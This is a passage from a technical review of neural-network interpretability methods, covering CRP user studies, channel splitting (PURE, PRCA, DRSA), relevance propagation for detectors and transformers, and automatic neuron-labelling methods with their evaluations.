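The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and did not need any knowledge of AI. There were 25 for each of five types of explanation. Each person read instructions for one type and saw 14 examples, seven from each network. For each example, they said whether the border had affected the prediction and rated both their confidence and the clarity of the explanation from 0 to 9.

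Four groups saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP (which hides different combinations of regions to estimate how much each region contributes) and Grad-CAM (which combines the channels of a late layer into a coarse map). The fifth group saw the four most relevant channels of a late layer, each with its CRP heatmap, the masked input, masked reference images chosen by RelMax, and a suggested label.

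| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the border affected the prediction, the CRP group recognized this in 89.1% of cases, compared with 74.9% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% for integrated gradients. When the border had no effect, the three groups correctly said so in 72.6%, 52.6% and 49.7% of cases, so even the CRP group wrongly blamed it more than a quarter of the time.

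Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. The group with integrated gradients was the most confident but did little better than chance. CRP was the most useful but was rated the least clear, though only slightly below Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some participants.

The lead in accuracy over the next best method is 17 percentage points, and they report a p-value below 0.0008 for the comparison with each of the other methods. They write that they chose 25 participants per group so that the differences would become significant. If they chose that number after seeing results, the p-values overstate the evidence somewhat, but a lead this large would still be hard to dismiss.

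However, the participants only had to decide whether one named artifact mattered, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the outcome. The examples also left out cases in which the border had a moderate effect.

The study doesn't test naming either. A captioning program had suggested the labels, and Achtibat and colleagues had refined them where necessary, so most of the interpretation was already done. The study also doesn't show which part of the CRP explanation helped. A label that mentioned a dark edge might have been enough by itself. With no ActMax group for comparison, the result is evidence only for the CRP explanation as a whole.

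### How far people agree

If naming is subjective, different people might name the same channel differently. In Bau and colleagues' test on AlexNet, a second group of raters thought most of the accepted human descriptions fit, but agreeing with someone else's phrase is easier than coming up with the same one.

Independent descriptions give a stricter test. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of descriptions of many neurons from seven networks. Three Mechanical Turk workers described each neuron. They saw the images that activated it most, with the important regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence summarizing everything inside those regions. The instructions included a warning that the regions "might all show the same thing, or they might show several different things". Workers took about 30 seconds and earned eight cents per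 neuron.

Agreement among the three sentences varied by network, which the paper attributes to some networks having clearer example images than others. It measures agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts. BERTScore counts "vehicle lights" and "headlights" as similar, but it doesn't show whether two people disagreed about the feature or only about how general to make the name. The task also differs from decoding as Achtibat and colleagues describe it, because a worker can follow the instructions by listing the contents of every region without finding a common property.

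*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gave people more freedom. Five annotators worked with photographs of 12 bird species, each with heatmaps of the features that a classifier had used. These features were not raw channels, because an added network had compressed 4,096 features into five for each species. The study kept only the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of the positive score, which yielded 1,502 heatmaps from 691 photographs. Annotators sorted the heatmaps into groups, which they could name, and could move, merge or discard items as they went.

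This design lets the observer make several of the choices above openly. Annotators can split one feature's heatmaps into two groups if they seem to show two things, and can put heatmaps from different features in the same group. They can also compare all the examples before deciding. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues considered this important because a concept may not be apparent from one image. They report that a large fraction of the heatmaps showed recognizable concepts and that the annotators agreed significantly on what these were, with some individual differences. Since annotators could leave out confusing heatmaps, this agreement probably applies more to the clear cases than to features in general.

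Agreement also can't show that a name is correct. Five people who see the bird with the red dot on its head may all write "red dot" even if the channel is responding to the stripes on its breast.

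## Splitting mixed channels and moving beyond image classifiers, 2022 to 2026

CRP and RelMax treat each channel as one concept, so the reference images for a polysemantic channel share no single feature. One channel late in a ResNet-50 responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another responds to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Masking doesn't help, because it only makes each image clearer individually.

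### Separating a channel by its inputs

Both examples come from Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, who assume that each feature reaches a mixed channel through its own set of lower channels, which they call a circuit. Their method, also called PURE, sorts a channel's reference images by circuit:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most.
2. For each image, pass the channel's activation down one layer and record the relevance of every lower channel.
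3. Group these lists of relevances with k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres and assigns each list to the nearest one.
4. Treat each group as a separate "virtual" neuron with its own reference images.

Assigning a new image to the nearest centre takes one short backward pass. The relevances come from the basic LRP rule, computed as activation times gradient. This rule is noisy in deep networks, but the noise should matter little here because relevance passes down only one layer.

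A hypothetical example shows why relevance can sort images better than activation. A channel adds the outputs of two lower channels, one for fur and one for grid lines, each with a weight of 1, and gives a third, for sky, a weight of 0.

| Photograph | Activations (fur, grid, sky) | Relevances (fur, grid, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 4, 0, 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
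| Maze on paper | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Hedge maze outdoors | 0, 4, 9 | 0, 4, 0 |

With two groups, k-means on the activations separates pictures with sky from pictures without. On the relevances, it separates dogs from mazes.

Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with an earlier method that clusters the activations of the channel's own layer, which also reflect everything else in the picture. They cropped each reference image to the relevant part and measured the distances between crops with CLIP, a model that places similar pictures close together. A good split gives small distances within groups and large ones between them. PURE separated the crops better than activation clustering on a ResNet-34, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, and for any number of groups from two to five. Activation clustering went wrong, for example, on a channel for vegetation on the horizon, because the pictures also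 contained varying aeroplanes and boats. The paper reports the distances only in charts.

PURE performed almost as well as grouping the crops by appearance with another image model, DINOv2, and it takes less computation because it needs neither the crops nor a second model. CLIP is also a questionable way to evaluate the splits. Channel 271 of the ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the channel may be responding to the same feature in both. The evaluation involved no human participants, so it remains unclear whether the split channels are easier to name.

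Splitting the images in two made each group much more uniform for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels in the ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. The split made little difference for most channels, which suggests that they hold one feature each. Yet three of the five channels that Dreyer and colleagues drew at random looked mixed. One of these had three meanings and so needed more than two groups, but the user has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

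PURE selects the 100 images by how strongly they activate a channel, so it sorts what triggers the channel but shows little about how the classifier uses it. The next layer receives the same kind of number from the channel whether a letter or an orca activated it, so the network has to rely on other channels to tell the two apart. The virtual neurons therefore help people interpret the channel, but the network does not compute with them separately.

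### Directions chosen by relevance

Splitting channels one by one doesn't help when a concept is spread over several of them. The activations at one position of a layer form a vector $a$ with one entry per channel, and any direction in that space is a mixture of channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) search for the directions that carry the most relevance. They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations and then rotates them back, which leaves the output unchanged. They choose the rotation by optimizing an objective, whereas Bau and colleagues had rotated a layer at random.

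A group of directions spans a subspace. If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ hold these directions, the basic LRP rule gives the subspace a relevance of

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c), \qquad c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j}$$

with $c_j = 0$ for inactive neurons. The vector $c$ describes how the output responds to each activation. Chormai and colleagues call it the context vector.

*Principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) looks for the single subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of images:

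$$\max_U\; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$, which standard software finds directly. Replacing $c$ with $a$ turns the method into principal component analysis (PCA) without centring, which depends only on how the activations vary.

In the two-channel network at the input (2, 1), the activations are $a = (3, 1)$ and the context vector is $c = (1, 6)$. For this single input, the possible choices compare as follows:

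| Direction | Weights of A and B | Relevance | Relevance of the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Channel B | 0, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| PCA | 0.95, 0.32 | 9 | 0 |
| PRCA | 0.65, 0.76 | 14.12 | −5.12 |

Every row sums to 9, so the rotation conserves relevance. But the PRCA direction's relevance exceeds the entire output, and the remainder is negative. A direction with high relevance therefore doesn't necessarily account for the output by itself.

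Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes and seven classes of the scene dataset Places365. For each class, they computed one direction from 10,000 activation vectors taken from 500 training images. For new images, they made a heatmap from the relevance in that direction, removed the highlighted patches, and recorded how the class score fell. Lower scores after removal indicate a better heatmap.

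| Heatmap based on | VGG-16, TorchVision version | VGG-16, Network Dissection version | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

One PRCA direction does about as well as the whole layer, and clearly better than the most relevant channel on three of the four networks. On the fourth, ResNet-18, the differences between PRCA, the most relevant channel and PCA are smaller than the reported error of up to 0.42. This is awkward for anyone decoding individual channels, because it suggests that the evidence for a class often lies along a mixture of channels. Selecting by relevance doesn't always help either, since the most relevant channel beats the PCA direction on only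 two networks and does worse on the other two.

*Disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA) divides the layer into several subspaces so that each captures a different part of the evidence. It discards negative relevance and combines the rest with generalized means:

$$M^p(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The method averages relevance across images with $p = 2$, which favours peaks, so relevances of 8 and 0 on two images give 5.7, while 4 and 4 give 4. Each subspace therefore tends to specialize in certain images. Across subspaces, the method averages with $p = 0.5$, which favours balance, so totals of 5 and 5 give 5, while 9 and 1 give 4. No direct solution exists, so the procedure starts from a random rotation and improves it by gradient ascent.

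With four subspaces, DRSA split the evidence for "basketball" in one photograph into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. To test this more widely, Chormai and colleagues removed the top patches of all four heatmaps in parallel. On the TorchVision VGG-16, the score, where lower is better, was 2.81 for DRSA, 3.36 for groups of channels that Network Dissection had labelled, 4.07 for random subspaces and 5.97 for the undivided map. Random subspaces achieved about 60% of DRSA's improvement over the undivided map, so that share comes simply from having four maps. The score also improves when the parts lie in different places, so the test can't show whether DRSA separates an object's colour from its texture.

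One of their baselines replaces $c$ with $a$ and keeps everything else the same, so it directly compares relevance with activation. Relevance did better on both versions of VGG-16 (2.81 against 3.20, and 2.53 against 2.80). The two tied at 1.96 on the NFNet-F0. Relevance was also slightly ahead on the ResNet-18 (2.16 against 2.40), but the difference was within the reported error.

A subspace found this way is specific to one class, whereas a channel is shared by all classes. A person still has to look at the subspace's heatmaps and decide that it represents "outfits".

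### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and a detector draws a labelled box around each object. Ordinary heatmaps add little for these models because they mostly reproduce the predicted outline. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore extended CRP to both kinds of model as L-CRP in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022).

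Applying CRP to detectors and segmentation models instead of image classifiers changes only the start of the backward pass. For a detector, relevance starts at the class score of one chosen box. To explain a segmentation of "bus", every pixel that the model assigns to that class starts with a relevance of 1 and all others with 0. The user can restrict the starting pixels further, for example to the wheels. Below the output, the CRP mask works as it does in a classifier, and one channel still stands for one concept.

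Dreyer and colleagues used these models to run a comparison that the earlier VGG-16 experiment lacked. For 100 predictions, in several layers of each model, they switched off channels in order of either relevance or activation and scored each ordering by how much the output fell, with higher scores being better.

| Order in which channels go off | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
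| LRP, z-plus | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| LRP, gamma | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, epsilon | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

UNet and DeepLabV3+ segment images, and the two YOLO models detect objects. Every version of LRP beats both activation rankings on every model. Every version also wins when the experiment runs in reverse and restores channels to an empty layer, though on YOLOv6 the epsilon rule leads mean activation by only 1.37 to 1.35. LRP does better because, in a street scene for example, channels for cars, people and trees are all active, but few of them matter for one particular person.

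However, the plain gradient does best on DeepLabV3+, so much of the advantage seems to come from using any score that depends on the chosen output. LRP's special rules are not always needed to get it. The experiment also covers only which channels matter in a given picture, not which reference images describe a channel best.

Relevance scores also leave fewer channels to inspect. With the gamma rule, between 18% and 42% of channels accounted for 80% of the total, depending on the model, compared with 44% to 68% for maximum activation. Activation scores varied less between images of the same class, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to channels that fire whenever a feature is present, whether or not the model uses it.

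#### Dogs and frisbees

To find out whether a model relies on an object's surroundings, Dreyer and colleagues gave each channel a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or outline. In YOLOv6, channels with high scores for "person" seemed to detect kites, horses, beaches and splashing water. A channel's score depends on the class. One channel responds to a wavy texture found in blankets on beds, birds' feathers and the water around boats, so it describes the background for a boat but the animal itself for a bird.

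Computing the same score from activations gives values that are too high. A channel for giraffe skin fires on every giraffe in the picture, so when the explanation is for one giraffe, the others count as background. Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores by altering the background and recording how much each channel's relevance changed. The scores' correlation with this change was modestly higher for L-CRP (0.55 to 0.80) than for activation (0.50 to 0.71). The typical error differed more, at 0.17 for L-CRP and 0.40 for activation. This check gives L-CRP an advantage because it measures changes in relevance, which L-CRP also uses.

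Their interventions are more convincing. Channels for dogs were relevant when YOLOv6 detected a frisbee in a photograph, and when they painted the dog out, the model missed the frisbee. Across a larger set of images, switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was none. The effect is small, but general damage to the network is unlikely to explain it, since that should also have lowered the score in images without dogs.

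Similarly, switching off channels for people hurt surfboard detection more than switching off channels for surfboards hurt the detection of people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so a person is a useful clue to a surfboard but not the reverse.

### Attention layers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one by a vector. Its attention layers then let the patches exchange information. Each patch produces a query, a key and a value. Comparing one patch's query with every key gives a set of attention weights $A$, and the patch's new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

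$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The older LRP rules assume that a neuron adds up inputs with fixed weights, but in an attention layer the weights depend on the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) identifies three operations in transformers where these rules fail and derives replacements from Taylor expansions.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and applying the epsilon rule to each factor while treating the other as fixed doubles the relevance. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the result, 2, also has a relevance of 2. The epsilon rule then gives the weight and the value a relevance of 2 each, for a total of 4. AttnLRP gives each factor half, so both get 1 and relevance is conserved.

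**The softmax.** With all inputs at zero, a softmax over $N$ entries still outputs $1/N$ for each. Some older variants forced all relevance onto the inputs anyway. An input of zero could then hold relevance, and the next step down divided by that zero. On one text passage, this produced relevances of up to $10^{15}$, where AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP expands the softmax at its actual input $x$ and lets a constant term absorb what is left over. With $s_i$ for the outputs and $R'_i$ for their relevances, input $i$ gets

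$$R_i = x_i \left(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\right)$$

An input of zero now always has zero relevance. For inputs of 2 and 0, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger output has a relevance of 1 and the other has none, the input of 2 receives 0.24 and the constant receives the remaining 0.76.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so the slope in that direction is almost zero, and a Taylor expansion at the actual input assigns nearly all relevance to the constant term. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as a fixed number, which passes relevance through the division unchanged. AttnLRP keeps this solution and derives it from an expansion around zero.

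CP-LRP, the method by Ali and colleagues, also treats the attention weights as fixed. This avoids the problem with the softmax, but the queries and keys then get no relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, with 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area indicates a better heatmap.

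| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

AttnLRP scores highest, but nearly all of its gain over plain CP-LRP comes from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's new attention rules add only 0.13 more. Achtibat and colleagues call this difference minimal for standard vision models and recommend skipping the softmax if speed matters. The attention rules made a larger difference in their language model tests, which left out the gamma rule (10.93 against 7.85 for LLaMa 2 on Wikipedia text).

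The gamma parameter needs tuning for each vision transformer. Large values risk the same convergence between classes as z-plus, and this test would not reveal it.

### From channels to sparse features

The feed-forward layers of a vision transformer apply the same weights to every patch, so each neuron produces a grid of outputs over the image, much as a convolutional filter does. One could therefore decode the neuron like a channel. AttnLRP supplies the relevances that CRP and RelMax would need to do this. Some earlier implementations could not supply them for these layers because, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, they left the feed-forward blocks out of the backward pass.

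Achtibat and colleagues decoded neurons in a language model, Phi-1.5. For a prompt about where ice bears live, they used relevance to identify neuron 3948 in layer 17 as important for the answer "Arctic". To name the neuron, they collected the sentences that activated it most, which mentioned cold temperatures, and used AttnLRP only to highlight the words responsible. They did not use RelMax, which chooses examples by relevance, although several of them had proposed it. When they switched neuron 3948 off and strongly amplified another that they had linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store, which confirms that the neurons influence the answer.

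Sparse autoencoders go further from the channel. Such a network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. If feature $k$ has strength $f_k$ and direction $d_k$, the calculation that gives a subspace its relevance also works here:

$$R_k = f_k\, (d_k^\top c)$$

The autoencoder's reconstruction error keeps the remaining relevance. RelMax could rank images by a feature's relevance just as it does for a channel. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, the documentation of AttnLRP's software, proposes labelling neurons or sparse-autoencoder features in language models by combining relevance with activation maximization. The examples would be chosen by activation there too.

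Other work concerns the backward pass itself. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software already records, and each operation passes relevance on once it has received all of its own. This should spare users from writing rules for every new architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules for transformers have neglected information about the position of each token or patch. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between LRP and the direct test of removing one input at a time. If the two disagree about inputs, relevance scores for hidden features also need to be checked by switching those features off.

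## Replacing the human reader with automatic descriptions, 2022 to 2026

A person naming every channel in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 would have to look at more than 16,000 reference images, at eight per channel. From 2022, researchers automated this work with models that connect images with text. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and SemanticLens all select their images by activation, not relevance, so their labels describe what activates a channel. Papers on these methods usually call a channel a "neuron".

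### A captioner trained on human sentences

MILAN learned to describe channels from the Mechanical Turk sentences in MILANNOTATIONS. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced both. MILAN labels a channel in four steps:

1. Find the 15 images that activate the channel most, and mark the regions where its activation exceeds the 99th percentile.
2. Pass the marked regions to a captioning network trained on the human sentences, and keep 50 likely descriptions.
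3. Estimate with a language model how common each description is for channels in general.
4. Choose the description with the highest score.

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of marked regions and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that would fit almost any channel. If the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.06, while the language model gives them 0.05 and 0.0005, the scores are −1.70 and −1.29, so the more specific phrase scores higher.

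MILAN does not need a predefined list of labels, but it depends on what the workers chose to write. On four networks left out of its training, its BERTScore against human sentences was between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. It made some obvious errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving out the cupcakes in a channel for dog faces and cupcakes. Other descriptions, such as "similar color patterns", were too vague to be useful.

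Better captioners have not helped much. *DeViL* (2023) trained two newer models on the same sentences and reports average BERTScores of 0.381 and 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN. These scores measure agreement with people, which doesn't show that a description is correct. A more direct test in the MILAN paper was to delete neurons that its descriptions linked to text. This made a classifier more robust on pictures where text was a misleading clue.

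### Matching activations to a word list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed no human descriptions. They relied on CLIP, which places texts as well as pictures in one space, so that a picture lies close to words that suit it. The user supplies a set of images, which need no labels, and a list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The method works as follows:

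1. Compute with CLIP how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the images through the network and record the channel's average activation on each one.
3. Choose the word whose fit across the images best matches the activations.

The third step needs a measure of similarity, and the choice matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the class units of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the list. Plain cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of the units. Their own measure, SoftWPMI, found it for 95.0%:

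$$\text{sim}(t) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 + q_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$. The weight $q_x$ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. If a word has zero probability on an image, that image multiplies the word's overall probability by 0.002 if it is the top image and by 0.03 if it is the hundredth. If the weight were exactly 1, the factor would be zero, and one odd image could rule out the correct word.

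The test behind the 95% figure was favorable, because the right answer was always on the list and the images came from ImageNet, like the network's training data. Accuracy fell to 70.5% with images from Broden and to 46.2% with the small pictures of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Hidden channels are even harder to describe. Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found a good match for 65.5% on average.

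However, the method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

CLIP-Dissect can also name things that none of its images show. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with those images the method gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This makes the labels of hidden channels harder to check, because a person looking at the same pictures can't tell a correct inference from an accidental association in CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng also note that the method has difficulty detecting low-level patterns, because it reduces each channel to one number per image and ignores where the channel was active.

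### Contrast with weakly activating images

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, uses weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. It crops the strongly activating images, uses CLIP to find captions for them in a large collection such as LAION-400m, and ranks the words in those captions to find a few that the images share. It then uses the weakly activating images to discard spurious words. For example, if the captions for a bow-tie channel also mention shirts, FALCON can drop "shirt" because pictures of shirts barely activate the channel.

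The user still chooses the caption collection, which limits the possible words. FALCON mainly produces a short list of words for each feature. A learned linear transformation can carry these words over to another network's features. The contrast is a sensible idea, but FALCON's labels did poorly in a later independent test, described below.

### SemanticLens and its unlabelled channels

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* brings relevance back in, though not to select the images. The method takes a channel's most activating images and crops each one with CRP, cutting away parts whose relevance is below 1% of the maximum. A foundation model such as CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average $\vartheta_k$ represents channel $k$. About 30 crops are enough for a stable average on ImageNet. For a label $t$ with text vector $\vartheta_t$, the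 score is

$$s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector of an empty text. The second term is the same for every label, so it can't change which label wins. It works as a threshold: a channel no closer to any label than to the empty text gets no label. A user can also search in the other direction by typing "watermark" and retrieving the closest channels.

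Averaging represents polysemantic channels poorly. If half of the crop embeddings point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either. The paper reports lower alignment scores for a VGG-16 and attributes them partly to such channels.

CRP also scores how much each channel contributes to a class, so SemanticLens can combine a label for a channel's response with a measure of its use. For the class "ox" in a ResNet-50, the user listed valid features, such as curved horns, and suspicious ones. Some relevant channels matched nothing on the list. A person then had to inspect them and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. (The paper gives the index "neuron 179 in layer 3" both to the channel for Indian people and to one for long fur. This is probably a misprint, since it also places a neuron 1,569 in that layer, which has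 only 1,024 channels.)

The researchers checked these findings by generating pictures without an ox. Pictures that showed only a cart, a palm tree or an Indian person rarely scored as high for "ox" as real photographs of oxen did. When pictures showed all three, "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for more than half of them. This is good evidence, independent of CLIP and CRP, that the model uses the surroundings. An audit of 26 other classes found that predictions for every class relied on some background or spurious feature, such as snow for "shovel".

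### Testing a label with generated images

Each of these methods came with its own way of measuring success. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a common test. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the channel more. With control activations $A_0$ and activations on generated pictures $A_1$, the two scores are

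$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0||A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b] \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the generated picture activates the channel more than the control photograph, so a random label should score about 0.5. The mean activation difference, or MAD, measures how much more the generated pictures activate the channel on average. Suppose three control photographs give activations of 0, 1 and 2, and two generated pictures give 1.5 and 3. The generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, and the MAD is 1.25.

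Kopf and colleagues first tested the scores on class units, whose meaning is known. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on four networks, while random names had between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared labels for 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. The labeling methods included MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which picks the annotated category that a neuron separates best from the rest.

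| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by that score, though it does so on real photographs rather than generated images. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect leads on all the convolutional networks. MILAN is close to chance, and so was FALCON in a separate comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18. Scores generally fell towards the lower layers, where words for colours and textures are harder to find. Part of MILAN's low score may come from the test itself, because a text-to-image model can't make a useful picture from a label like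 "white areas" or "nothing", though such labels wouldn't help a person much either.

CoSy tests whether pictures generated from a label activate the channel, but not whether other things activate it too, so a label that is too narrow can still score well. If a channel responds to all cat-like animals, for example, pictures generated from "lynx" will activate it.

A label that correctly describes what a channel is used for can get a lower MAD than one that names a stronger trigger. Channel 350 of VGG-16 activates most on brightly coloured cars but seems to matter most for alligators and crocodiles. Suppose its activation on control photographs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while generated pictures of cars give an average of 5 and generated pictures of reptile scales give 3. "Coloured cars" then gets a MAD of 4 and "reptile scales" gets 2. To measure the channel's use instead,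 one could switch it off while the network classifies the generated pictures and record how far the class score falls.

### Several labels for one channel

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), by a team that overlaps with CoSy's, describes each polysemantic neuron with five labels, though so far in language models and not in vision models. PRISM samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, rather than taking only the top examples. It groups the excerpts by meaning with k-means, then uses a large language model to name what the 20 most activating excerpts in each group share.

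The similarity between the five labels then indicates whether the neuron has one meaning or several. OpenAI had described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

PRISM uses a version of CoSy in which a model writes texts instead of generating pictures. PRISM checks the labels by giving neurons descriptions that belong to other neurons, and by labelling groups of random sentences.

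| Labels for GPT-2 XL | AUC of the best of five | Average AUC of all five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| From other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Picking the best of five labels raises the score even when the labels are wrong, so the right-hand column is the fairer measure. It shows that the labels are informative but that many of the five are weak, so a reader still has to decide which to believe.

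Unlike PURE, PRISM groups examples by their meaning, as represented by a separate language model. It may therefore split one of the network's concepts into two, as CLIP seemed to do with toy windmills and dogs' ears. Both methods require someone to choose the number of groups. SemanticLens computes a related score for vision models by splitting a channel's crops into two groups and measuring the distance between them, but it doesn't name the groups.

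### Language models and agents as labellers

Newer methods use general-purpose models, which can write a description without special training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) shows a model up to five strongly activating examples and asks for one short sentence describing them. It then tests whether the sentence distinguishes new activating examples from random ones. Overlaying heatmaps on the images typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2. This score accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The paper describes these results as early, but they suggest that highlighting helps models as well as people. The instructions forbid hedging, so the model has no good way to report that the examples have nothing in common.

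*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies a text-only method to sparse autoencoder features. A captioner describes image patches, and a language model uses the captions and the feature's activations to propose an explanation. The same language model then predicts activations from the explanation. In one example, a patch of grass has an activation of 5 out of 10 and a patch of cloudy sky has 6. The captions mention lush blades and a serene atmosphere. The language model can identify a feature that responds to a fine pattern of light and dark only if the captioner mentioned that pattern.

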